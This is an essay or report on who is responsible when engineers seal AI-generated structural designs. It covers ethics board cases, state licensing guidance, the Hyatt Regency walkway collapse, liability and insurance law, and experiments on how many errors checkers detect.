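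In Case 24-2, the board applied the newer definition unevenly. The AI had written the report before Engineer A checked it, yet the board accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, citing the thorough review as a reason. For the plans, the board quoted the strict definition but also faulted the lack of a comprehensive verification process, which would not matter if late review could never be enough. Engineer A's early involvement in the report, gathering the information and writing the prompts, does not clearly explain the different treatment, because the engineer also supplied the information for the plans. The clearest difference was the depth of the review, so the case supports the strict argument less than the definition it quotes does.

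### How much direction counts as involvement

The strict argument also assumes that a reviewing engineer had no part in the design. Most engineers who use an AI tool will at least have written the brief, but in Alabama that probably isn't enough to put them in responsible charge. The state's definition requires the engineer to have made decisions on technical matters of design and to have exercised professional judgement in all the engineering matters that the documents contain. A brief can leave an agent like the one that Jiang and colleagues tested to choose the cores, the walls and the sizes of the columns, in which case an engineer who supplied only the brief has made few of the important structural decisions.

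An engineer can direct the AI much more closely. Before the run, they can set the loads, the load path and how each beam is supported. They can inspect the model before the analysis, reject a poor layout and give the agent reasons for changing it. This is close to how an engineer directs a junior colleague, and it matches what the ethics board asked of Engineer A. NSPE's definition, last revised in 2019, allows "others" to make engineering decisions under an engineer's supervision and control. "Others" presumably meant people, but the board wrote in Case 24-2 about keeping responsible charge over an AI tool, so it seems to accept that directing an AI can count as responsible charge.

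The speed of these systems makes such direction difficult. If an agent finishes designing a building in a few minutes, an engineer can take part only by making it stop and wait. Requests for confirmation help only if the engineer thinks about the answer, and an engineer in a hurry could accept the defaults as readily as the script did in Luo and colleagues' tests.

The speed of AI design also makes it hard to say when a design is finished. A human team may take weeks to develop a design, and everyone can tell work in progress from the final drawings. With an AI, an engineer can look at a complete design, change one constraint, run the agent again, and then call the first version a draft. The timing of the engineer's input is therefore a poor test of involvement. A better test is who decided on the loads, the supports and the load path, and whether the engineer can give reasons for those decisions.

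An engineer who only changes a few details of a finished design is not in responsible charge of it. Engineer A had adjusted the groundwater plans to suit the site, but the board still ruled against the engineer. In Case 19-11, which the board summarised in Case 20-6, an engineer sealed an alarm manufacturer's plans with changes to the panel and a new interface to connect it to existing speakers. The board found that the engineer was not in responsible charge because the engineer had no part in the initial design and no control over the manufacturer's changes. It advised the engineer to seal only the interface drawings and, if necessary, have the manufacturer find another engineer to seal the rest.

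That solution isn't available for an AI-generated frame, because no other engineer can seal the parts the reviewer left alone. The reviewer has one advantage over the engineer in the alarm case, since nobody else controls later changes to the design. But an adjustment is evidence only about the part adjusted. If the AI has modeled the ends of a beam as fixed when they can actually rotate, the engineer might move a column, thicken a slab and correct several notes on the drawings, yet leave that error in place.

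The strict argument therefore works against an engineer in a state like Alabama who receives a complete AI-generated design, perhaps from a client or a software vendor, and only reviews it. It does not prevent engineers from designing with AI, as long as they make or direct the main decisions. It can also produce an awkward result for safety. Suppose one engineer receives a finished design, builds a separate model from separate assumptions and finds that the results agree. Another follows the agent's work and approves each step with little thought. The first has much better evidence that the structure will stand, but the second may have the better claim to involvement.

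The British rules for trunk roads avoid this problem by assigning design and checking to different people. The designer makes the decisions, and for riskier structures a separate team or organisation checks them with its own models. The checker stays independent by keeping out of the design, but an American engineer of record must take part in the design to have responsible charge of it. An engineer who only reviews an AI-generated design is like a British checker, except that there is no human designer. A firm would normally need two people to have both a responsible designer and an independent check.

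### Checking the output or being able to reproduce it

American licensing boards have begun to write guidance on AI, and they do not all ask for the same thing. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, or NCEES (2025), to which the state boards belong, adopted a position statement on AI at its 2025 annual meeting. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors included the full text, statement 6.10, with its letter to licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, licensed professionals should assess AI outputs critically and perform "independent checks" before using them. They should also be able to verify the results from clear records of the methods, data sources and assumptions. The statement doesn't define "independent", but it assigns the checks to the professional who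 uses the AI, so the word seems to mean independent of the AI rather than performed by a second engineer.

In July 2025, North Carolina's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which require the engineer to keep direct control of the work and oversee all the data that goes into the AI. The engineer must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

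NCEES asks engineers to make independent checks on each job, while the North Carolina clause concerns whether they could do the design without AI. An engineer could have that ability and never use it, although the state's guidelines also call for regular review and validation of AI outputs. An engineer who could not design a tall concrete core without AI might still manage a few independent checks on one. The North Carolina clause would rule that engineer out, whereas NCEES would have to rely on a separate part of its statement, which forbids using AI to work outside one's competence.

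Reproducing the output can sensibly be read to mean that the engineer could justify the design, or produce an equally sound one, by ordinary methods. It can hardly mean arriving at exactly the same design, because two good engineers would often choose different columns for the same building, and Qin and colleagues found that the same AI model often gave both acceptable and unacceptable answers to the same brief.

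An engineer can also reproduce a mistake. An engineer who starts from the earlier beam model, with its wrongly fixed ends, will get 53.3 kNm again. To arrive at 80 kNm, the engineer would have to go back to the drawings and decide how the ends are really held. An independent check is more likely to catch this, but only if its assumptions are independent as well as its arithmetic, and the NCEES wording would allow a weaker check. The North Carolina requirement serves a different purpose, keeping out engineers who could not tell which figure was more plausible, so a board could reasonably ask for both.

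### Telling the client and the checker

Case 24-2 is unclear about whether engineers should disclose their use of AI. NSPE's code requires engineers to give credit to those to whom it is due, and in Case 83-3 the ethics board had applied this to significant contributions by other people. In Case 24-2, the board reasoned that the AI was not a human contributor but had shaped both of Engineer A's documents so much that disclosure was warranted under the same section of the code. But it concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to disclose the AI to the client, because AI resembles other engineering software. The board then encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

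These statements are consistent only if "warranted" means advisable, not required. The board also compared the AI to an intern whose work the engineer must direct and challenge when it discussed supervision, but to ordinary design software when it ruled on disclosure. Its conclusion is still defensible, because engineers do not usually tell a client which intern drew a sheet or which program analysed a frame, and the client has the engineer's seal in either case.

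The case for telling the people who check the design is stronger than the case for telling the client, but the board was asked only about the client. Permit reviewers who defer to an engineer's explanation, as in Washington State, would want to know if the AI made the choice and the engineer found a reason for it afterwards. Checkers in Britain also need the designer to tell them which underlying model was used, so that they can follow IStructE's advice to avoid it.

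### Which texts bind, and how boards enforce them

Of these texts, only state statutes and board rules legally bind an engineer. Case 24-2 and NSPE's definition of responsible charge can influence a licensing board, but NSPE cannot suspend a licence. The NCEES statement urges state boards to develop their own guidelines or rules and has no legal force until they do. The Idaho board sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board's letter also reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

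The North Carolina guidelines explain a binding rule, which forbids engineers to seal work unless they were in responsible charge of it. The rule requires direction "throughout the development of the work" and the ability to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The guidelines also require engineers to be able to reproduce the output, but that requirement does not appear in the passages they quote from the rule. An engineer who broke only that requirement might therefore have a defence, though it could be weak in practice. According to an ethics presentation from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026), engineers carry the burden of demonstrating responsible charge, and someone who could neither explain nor reproduce a design would find it hard to do so.

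In 2024, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors declined to issue a new opinion on AI because it judged that existing law and board rules already dealt with it adequately. It reminded engineers not to use AI on projects for which they lacked established competence, and to protect their clients' data. General rules don't go out of date when the tools change, but they leave more for the individual engineer to interpret and for the board to decide if someone complains.

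The rules changed little in 2026. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) listed 96 motions for the council's August meeting, none of which would have amended the AI statement. One motion, which NCEES (2026) summarized in June, would change the council's model law, which states can use as a template. It would define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Read literally, this could favour late reviewers, because an engineer can control a document without having developed the design in it. But the committee said it only meant to clarify the language, and the wording would bind engineers only in states that enacted it. In New Jersey, a legislative committee advanced a bill in May for a model policy on licensed professionals' use of generative AI (Woolston, 2026, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*).

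Boards punish the misuse of seals, but the recent cases involve no AI. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (2026) upheld proposed fines of $20,000 each for a firm and an engineer without a current licence. Plans for a public pool carried the seal of a former employee who had left in 2023 and neither prepared nor approved them. In the US Virgin Islands, an engineer let someone else put his seal on land surveys he had no part in, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. The man who produced the surveys had the seal built into his standard drawings and testified that "everyone does it".

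These cases were easy to decide because the engineer named on the seal had done none of the work. An engineer who seals an AI-generated design after a quick look has done some of it, and a board would have to judge whether that was enough. No published disciplinary ruling on such a design seems to exist yet. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggested in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators handling a complaint look beyond whether the engineer used AI and ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output.

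A sealed drawing doesn't show whether the engineer chose the structural system or first saw it an hour before signing, so an investigator would need good records to find out. Under the North Carolina guidelines, engineers should keep the data they gave the AI, what it returned and how they validated the results. With dated versions of the prompts and models, a board could see which decisions the engineer made and what they changed before applying the seal.

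## The Hyatt Regency collapse and liability for designs made by others

An engineer's seal can cover work that others do after it is applied. Two Missouri engineers lost their licences partly on that ground after two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The company that made the steelwork had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, and the engineers had approved the change without calculating its effect. They argued that designing the failed connections was the steel company's job. An engineer who seals an AI-generated design might make a similar argument about the AI.

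### How one rod became two

The hotel's second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods, three on each side, ran from the roof down through both walkways. Each walkway rested on hollow steel cross-beams, and a nut and washer on the rod supported each end of a beam from below. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) puts the design load on each of these connections at 20,300 pounds (90 kN). The nut under a fourth-floor beam had to hold up only the fourth-floor walkway, because the rod carried the lower walkway's load through a hole in the beam without pressing on the beam.

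The fabricator, Havens Steel, used two sets of rods instead. The first set ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beams. The second set hung the lower walkway from those beams, four inches further in. The lower walkway now pulled down on the beams above it, so each nut under a fourth-floor beam had to hold up its share of both walkways, a design load of 40.7 kips. The forces in the rods stayed the same, so someone who checked only the rods would have found no difference between the two arrangements.

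To meet the building code's margin of safety, each fourth-floor connection should have held at least 68 kips. The Bureau's investigators estimated from laboratory tests that the actual connections could hold 18.6 kips on average, barely enough for the weight of the walkways. On the evening of the collapse, the most heavily loaded connection carried about 21.4 kips, 18.9 from the structure and the rest from the people on it. The original arrangement also violated the code, with about 60% of the required capacity, but it would have held that evening.

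### What the engineers' review covered

The structural engineering firm was G.C.E. International. Its president, Jack Gillum, sealed the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals' ruling on their licences, explains why nobody designed the connection. Duncan testified that he had intended Havens to design it, but his drawings left out the loads Havens would have needed and did not mark the connection as Havens's responsibility. Havens assumed that the engineer had already designed it.

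Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed using two rods. The parties later disagreed about what they had said about this proposal by telephone, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. The change appeared on the shop drawings, which a fabricator uses to make the steelwork. G.C.E. received 42 shop drawings on 16 February 1979 and returned them ten days later with its review stamp. The contractor and the architect also stamped them.

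A G.C.E. technician compared the sizes and materials on the shop drawings with the design drawings, and asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two. Duncan, the engineer with the authority to stop the change, dismissed the question, saying it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". That was true of the forces in the rods, but not of the connection. Duncan did not calculate whether the connection was strong enough. He also did not sketch it or look for a drawing of it fully assembled, though doing so was standard practice. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of connections of this kind.

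The engineers had two more chances to find the fault. An architect asked Duncan whether the two-rod arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. In October 1979, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm reported that it had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

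The city's review did not help either. The Bureau's investigators obtained two relevant documents from that review, and both led to better fire protection for the walkway steel. The builders encased the steel in gypsum board, which made up about 13% of the weight of a typical span.

### Why the engineers' defence failed

In 1984, Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against both engineers and their firm. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and found grounds for discipline, and the board revoked the engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. The appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988.

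The commission found Duncan grossly negligent in preparing the drawing of the connection and in failing to review the shop drawings. It also found him guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the connection was safe when he did not know whether it was. Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failures because he had sealed the drawings. The commission also found Gillum himself grossly negligent, because he had sealed the drawing of the connection without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. The appeal court reversed one finding, that Gillum was guilty of misconduct over the atrium check, because the board had not included it in its complaint.

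Duncan and Gillum's main defence was that they were entitled to rely on Havens because structural engineers customarily let fabricators design steel connections. The court accepted that engineers could delegate this work to a fabricator, but held that they remained responsible for the result. Under Missouri's statute, engineers who sealed any document for a project became responsible for the whole project unless they attached a sealed statement naming the documents they were certifying and disclaiming responsibility for the rest. Gillum had attached no such statement. The court held that custom could not override a statute, so evidence about what other engineers did was irrelevant.

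The court also considered who would be responsible for the connection if the engineers were not. The statute exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, so the board had no authority over them. The judges found it inconceivable that the legislature had meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for engineering decisions made by unlicensed people. They called the engineer's duty non-delegable, meaning that an engineer remains responsible for work given to others.

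Gillum testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for what they drew. This is the most appealing part of his defence, because it is usually unfair to blame people for what they cannot control, but his firm reviewed the shop drawings and could have rejected them. The court treated his refusal to accept responsibility as further evidence of unprofessional conduct.

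### How the ruling would apply to an AI-generated design

No licensing board can discipline an AI system. The same was true of Havens's unlicensed staff, and that fact mattered most to the court. Under a statute like Missouri's, an engineer could not escape discipline by showing that competent firms routinely rely on the same software. Disclaiming the AI's drawings would not help either, because no other engineer could seal them.

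The misunderstanding between Duncan and Havens over who would design the connections could also happen again. The agent that Jiang and colleagues tested chooses beams and columns but not connections. If its drawings show a neat joint where a beam meets a column, a fabricator may assume that the engineer designed the joint, while the engineer assumes that the fabricator will. Marking on the drawings who must design each connection and what loads it must carry would prevent this with little extra work.

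The ruling is harder to apply to an engineer who reviews an AI-generated design carefully and still misses a fault. The commission defined gross negligence as conduct that shows "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and a careful reviewer is not indifferent. The case against Gillum also rested partly on Duncan's gross negligence. An AI system has no professional duty, so a board could not easily find it grossly negligent and then hold the engineer answerable for that negligence. The board would probably have to judge the engineer's own conduct, which would mostly be the review if the AI had supplied a finished design.

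The court said that the care an engineer owes is proportional to the harm a design could do, and it noted that the walkways hung over the hotel's main gathering place from connections with no backup. It also remarked that the faults in the original drawings might not have been critical if there had been a meaningful review of the shop drawings. An engineer who reviews an AI-generated design for a canopy over a station entrance as quickly as one for a garden shed would therefore find that review hard to defend. The board could act without waiting for an accident, because the court held that the engineers were open to discipline once their design went into the building.

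### Who would have to pay

An injured person, or a client with a defective building, needs to bring a separate legal claim for compensation, because an engineer's loss of licence doesn't provide any. No court seems to have decided such a claim over a faulty AI-generated structural design. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, included interviews with 21 people, among them engineers, lawyers, insurers and regulators (HPAC Engineering, *ACEC Research*, 2026). A couple of them said that litigation over AI-assisted engineering was beginning to develop, but the study names no case. Who would be liable therefore has to be worked out from existing law.

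A claim against the engineer or the firm would usually be for professional negligence. The claimant has to show that the engineer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused them harm. The test for a breach is the standard of care, roughly the skill and care that competent engineers would ordinarily use at the same time and place. As NSPE explains, the law does not require perfect performance unless the engineer has promised it in a contract. An engineer who missed a fault in an AI-generated design might owe no damages if they reviewed it as well as a competent colleague would have.

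Evidence about what other engineers do is therefore central in a negligence case, unlike in the Missouri licensing case, and so far there is little agreed practice for reviewing AI. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) has published guidelines on AI but warns that they do not establish any part of the standard of care, according to Insurance Journal's *5 Evolving Trends Shaping Architects and Engineers Coverage* (2025). Lawyers and insurers told the ACEC Research Institute that an AI's mistake becomes a legal problem when it affects an engineering decision without proper review. The institute adds in its study that courts may one day ask why an engineer did not use an AI tool for checking. If such tools become common and work well, an engineer who checks only by hand could fall below the standard.

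To avoid arguments about the standard of care, some Missouri claimants have cited the Hyatt ruling to claim that a seal alone creates a duty to people who are harmed, according to vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability*. The ruling gives this claim limited support because the court distinguished licensing discipline from a civil negligence claim.

An engineering firm is normally liable for its engineers' negligence and is also bound by its contract with the client. SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), by an engineer and a lawyer, argues that the engineer of record's firm must remain responsible for errors in sealed documents, however much of the work the software did.

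SGH's two writers also predicted that software companies would use their licence terms to disclaim all liability for their products' output and leave users to verify it. If the disclaimer is valid, an engineering firm that accepted it might pay for a collapse and recover nothing from the software maker. But a hotel guest who never accepted the licence is generally not bound by it and could bring a product liability claim. In many places, such a claim depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the maker was careless.

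U.S. law is still unsettled on when software counts as a product. The maker could also argue that the engineer's review was the decisive failure, particularly if it sold the tool only for use by licensed engineers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, will make European law clearer on both points. It treats software as a product, including software that customers use online. If a defective product and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the maker remains fully liable to the injured person, although it may be able to recover part of the cost from the other person. An engineer's failure to catch a defect would therefore not protect the software maker from an injured hotel guest's claim, and neither would the licence terms.

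The guest would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the guest shows it is likely. An occasional wrong answer might not make the software defective, because the directive's test is whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people may expect less from a tool whose output an engineer has to check. A defect would be easier to prove in a tool that fixed the ends of every beam without telling the user. The directive counts software as a product but not information, so the claim would have to concern the design tool and not just the drawing it produced.

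Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injury, death and damage to private property. A company that has to strengthen its own office building must still rely on its contracts and on national negligence law.

In most design disputes, the client makes the claim. But a client that gave the engineer wrong information about the site could share the blame, and one that operates the building may owe a duty to visitors. Liability would be less clear if a client generated the design with its own AI tool and hired an engineer to review it. The client would have chosen the tool and written the brief, but under a statute like Missouri's, the engineer who sealed the drawings would still answer to the licensing board. The contract could settle how the two share the cost. According to the ACEC Research Institute, some infrastructure owners have begun to add AI terms to their engineering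 contracts, though these mostly cover matters such as disclosure, approval and confidentiality.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that does not include ordinary structural design software. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can understand, question and override them. Makers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite evidence that it is wrong. This requirement would be useful for design agents if they were classed as high-risk.

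An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through a link to certain regulated products, such as lifts, machinery and medical devices, but the Act's list of product laws does not include the one on construction products. The second is through a listed use, and the one closest to structural design is critical infrastructure. There the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A program that chooses the beams for an office block has no such role, and neither does one that designs a road bridge, because it takes no part in operating the road.

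There could be exceptions in borderline cases. A system that monitors a bridge and closes it to traffic might be a safety component in operating the road, and AI built into a lift could fall under the rules for lifts. For most buildings in Europe, though, the requirement for a person to review the design comes from national building law, contracts and professional rules, as it did before the Act.

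### What insurers cover

Holding an engineer liable does little for an injured person if nobody can pay the damages. G.C.E.'s whole fee for the Hyatt was $247,500, which was tiny compared with the harm from the collapse. In practice, compensation for design errors depends heavily on professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover.

Most of the published evidence suggests that this cover still extends to engineers who use AI. NSPE and two other professional bodies survey American insurers every year. In NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), most insurers said they had not yet made AI part of their criteria for accepting a firm, but they were beginning to ask how firms supervised and reviewed AI-assisted work. They expected licensed engineers to verify that work as they would an intern's. The 2026 update of *Architects & engineers professional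 liability (A&E)*, by the broker Lockton, also reports that policy terms are stable, though insurers are examining firms' use of AI and the controls on it.

Insurers are nevertheless uneasy. Araullo (2026), in *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026*, reported that 80% of 15 leading American insurers surveyed by the broker Ames & Gough saw design firms' adoption of AI as a potential disruptor. The same share named structural engineering among the disciplines with the most severe claims. Nearly three quarters planned modest price rises, though more because of higher claim costs than because of AI.

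The best-known AI exclusion so far is for commercial general liability policies, which cover everyday accidents, such as a visitor tripping in the firm's office, but not usually design errors. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced this optional exclusion for generative AI in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. The wording is broad, and according to the broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, it may apply even if AI was only one of several causes of an injury. A builder working from an AI-generated design could therefore lose cover under its general policy, even if the engineer's professional policy still applied.

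Similar exclusions have begun to appear in professional policies. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (The Legal Intelligencer, 2026) reported in May that some insurers were excluding AI-related claims or capping what they would pay. The broker Risk Specialty Group (2026) claims in a press release that Berkley, a large American insurer, has an "absolute" AI exclusion that extends to errors and omissions cover. The broker sells policies, so it has an interest in alarming firms before they renew, and its release does not show how many engineering firms have accepted such a clause. Engineers can only find out whether their own policy contains one by reading it.

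The Legal Intelligencer also suggests that, even without an AI exclusion, an insurer could deny cover to a professional who relied on unverified AI output without supervision, by arguing that they never provided a "professional service". This is only a possible argument, and the article's main example is a law firm. But if a court accepted it, an engineer who sealed an AI-generated design without examining it could be fully liable and uninsured. Compensation would then be least likely for people harmed by the engineers who took the least care.

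### Responsibility without control

The law described so far places most of the burden on the engineer who signs. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies accidents with automated systems, argues that such burdens often fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, including, as Naughton summarises, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and an Air France crash. It concludes that people may be blamed for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over its behaviour. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

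A reviewing engineer could be in this position. The engineer did not train the model, may not know which errors it tends to make, and may not find out when the software company changes it. The employer may allow three hours for a review that needs three days. If the building fails, the seal makes the engineer easy to identify, while the software maker cites its licence terms.

An engineer can build a separate model, ask for more time, or refuse to seal the drawings. The people in some of Elish's cases lacked this kind of control. A pilot who has to take over from a failing automatic system, for example, may have only moments to understand the problem. By this standard, Gillum was not in a moral crumple zone, because his firm had the shop drawings for ten days and a technician had already asked about the relevant detail. Elish's objection is stronger when the engineer has no realistic way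 to check, because the tool's assumptions are hidden or the employer treats a refusal to sign as a failure to do the job. An employer that does this bears part of the blame. Missouri's board revoked G.C.E.'s certificate as well as the two engineers' licences.

Defenders of the present rules can reply that undivided responsibility makes people careful. An engineer who has to answer for the whole structure has more reason to check all of it than one who can blame the software. The Missouri court came close to this view when it described responsibility as something an engineer accepts, and is paid to accept, in exchange for the right to practise. An injured person might also struggle to recover damages from anyone if every party could blame another.

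The evidence for this reply is mixed. Missouri already held the engineer who sealed the drawings responsible for the entire project, but Gillum still did not review the critical drawing. He did not believe the rule applied to the fabricator's work, so it gave him no reason to check that work. The insurers in NSPE's survey also said that errors from insufficient oversight had become a common trigger for losses that reach the policy limit, although the firms involved knew they were liable. On the other hand, nobody designed the Hyatt connection because two firms each thought it was the other's job. This is good evidence for naming one person who must make sure that every part has a designer, whether or not the threat of punishment makes that person more careful.

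Elish's evidence is also limited, because a handful of famous accidents can show that blame sometimes falls on people with little control, but cannot show how often this happens or that buildings would be safer if engineers bore less of the blame. Neither side has the most useful evidence, which would be a comparison of how carefully engineers check designs when they bear all of the liability and when they share it.

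The two positions can be combined, because an engineer can be responsible for the whole design without being the only one liable. Under the EU directive, an injured person could claim against the software maker as well as the engineer, and neither could avoid liability by blaming the other. The maker's liability matters because one tool may serve hundreds of firms. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that insurers may start to model the risk that a single flaw in a widely used AI platform will lead to many claims at once. If a design tool wrongly treats beam ends as fixed by default, each engineer can catch the error only in the designs they review. The maker can correct it for everyone, but has less reason to if it never pays for the failures.

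## Experiments on how many errors engineers find when checking

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to measure how many errors engineers find when checking designs or models, nearly always ones made by people. This can't be inferred from an engineer's liability for the review. The experiments are few and small, but they suggest that checkers miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Engineers can also use a detection rate to calculate how much safety a check can add.

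### Planted errors in wind-load calculations

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know how many errors there were to find, and nobody knows that for a real design. Stewart and Melchers (1985), in *Human error in structural reliability IV*, therefore planted several errors in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and used it in a survey of practising structural engineers. They compared the effectiveness of the checking with the time spent, the size of each error and its effect on the design. A small error in the load that governs the design may change more beams than a large error in a minor load.

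*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) describes a formula that Kupfer and Rackwitz published in 1980. It gives the share of errors found after checking for time t as 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how fast the checker finds them. Under this formula, a checker who finds half the errors in the first hour finds half of the remaining errors in each later hour, reaching 75% after two hours and 87.5% after three.

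Stewart and Melchers concluded from their survey that the models in the literature were too simplistic, and they suggested alternatives. One weakness of the exponential curve is that it implies a checker with enough time will find every error. An engineer who wrongly believes that the ends of a beam are fixed could check the calculation all week without noticing the mistake. A more realistic curve would level off. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the errors are invisible to a particular checker, who finds half of the remaining visible errors each hour. The detection rate is 40% after one hour, 60% after two and 70% after three, and it never exceeds 80%.

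Any detection rate from such a survey comes from one set of calculations and one set of planted errors, so applying it to a whole building would be risky. Researchers can also plant only the errors they think of, which probably leaves out some that most engineers would overlook. Stewart and Melchers described their data as limited. The evidence on self-checks is weaker still, because the data in *Checking Models in Structural Design* came from undergraduates reassessing their own examination answers, while the data on detailed and overview checks came from practising engineers.

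### Experience and the quick look

Offices often rely on a senior engineer for an overview check. Stewart and Melchers also tested this kind of check in *Decision model for overview checking of engineering designs*, where respondents judged whether a structural design was undersized, correct or oversized. Their ability to judge correctly whether a design was safe did not depend on experience, but experience appeared to help engineers choose economical designs.

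This is a reason not to treat seniority as a substitute for checking. But judging the size of a member is a narrow task, and an experienced engineer may still be much better at noticing a gap in a load path or an unusual detail.

A quick hand calculation gives the reviewer a firmer basis for judgment than an impression. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2014), a difference of up to about 10% between the hand calculation and the software result is reassuring, while one of more than 20% means there is probably an error somewhere. This rule would catch the error in the earlier beam, whose ends were wrongly modelled as fixed, unless the reviewer also treated them as fixed in the hand calculation.

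### Errors that produce a plausible answer

Checking for odd results can find only the errors that cause them. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) gives an idea of how much this matters. It simulated the design of a concrete beam in eleven steps, such as looking up a limit in a table, calculating a depth and reading the amount of steel from a chart. At each step, the simulation randomly determined whether the designer made an error and how large it was.

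The error rates came mostly from surveys. Engineering students got about 1.3% of one-step calculations wrong, and the rate rose in proportion to the number of steps, reaching about 7.7% for six steps. Table look-ups also had an error rate of about 1.3%. Professional engineers who used a design chart of the relevant type misread it about 2% of the time.

The simulated designer went back over earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable. For the depth of the beam, "unreasonable" meant more than 50% away from the correct figure. The results, converted here to errors per 1,000 designs, were very uneven:

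| Kind of step | Errors before self-correction | Errors after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a ranked table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| All steps | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Calculation errors included misplaced decimal points, which can make a result absurd. But a designer who reads the wrong row of a table often gets a value close to the right one, so the share of errors that came from table look-ups rose from 18% before checking to 46% after it.

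The exact percentages depend on Stewart's assumptions, particularly the limits of what looks reasonable, and he simulated designers checking their own work. But the pattern is relevant to AI-generated designs. An agent that passes its calculations to analysis software makes few of the errors that are easiest to catch by judging whether a member's size looks reasonable. Its mistakes are more likely to resemble reading the wrong row of a table, such as using the live load for the wrong type of room, and the resulting beam may look normal.

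### A mistake hidden in an engineering model

An engineer checking a computer model may see only the inputs and results, whereas calculations on paper let the checker follow each line. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, tested whether engineers would notice a mistake in a model supplied by someone else. Their 54 participants were technical staff at Draper Laboratory, an American non-profit company that works largely on space and defence. Most had graduate degrees, and their median work experience was 12 years.

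The participants used a simulation of a catapult and tried to make the ball land 2.44 m away. They could vary seven factors, including the number of rubber bands, the launch angle and the material of the arm, each with two possible settings. The researchers told them to treat the simulation as if a colleague had given it to them, but did not mention that it swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. The heavier aluminium arm should have shortened the throw, but in the simulation it lengthened it. The error was substantial, because only two factors affected the distance more than the arm's material.

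Each participant ran eight trials. Half of the participants changed one factor at a time and kept the change if it improved the result. The other half followed a standard statistical plan in which any two trials differed in four of the seven factors. Such plans give precise estimates from few trials. Afterwards, the researcher asked whether the results had seemed reasonable and, if not, which factor was the cause. Of the 27 engineers who changed one factor at a time, 14 identified the arm as the cause. Only one of the 27 in the other group did.

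Savoie and Frey attribute the difference to the way people judge a new result, starting from an earlier one and adjusting for whatever has changed. If the only change is a heavier arm and the ball goes further, an engineer who expects a heavier arm to be slower has an immediate reason to doubt the result. If four factors have changed, the engineer must estimate and add up four effects before anything looks wrong. Video recordings fit this explanation, because the groups differed significantly in how likely participants were to look surprised by a result. Knowing the physics also helped, but less than the order of the trials did.

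Even in the more successful group, 13 of 27 experienced engineers missed the mistake. The researchers had also required them to predict each result before seeing it, to reduce the kind of complacency found in studies of automation bias. Engineers in an office seldom do this, so they might notice fewer mistakes.

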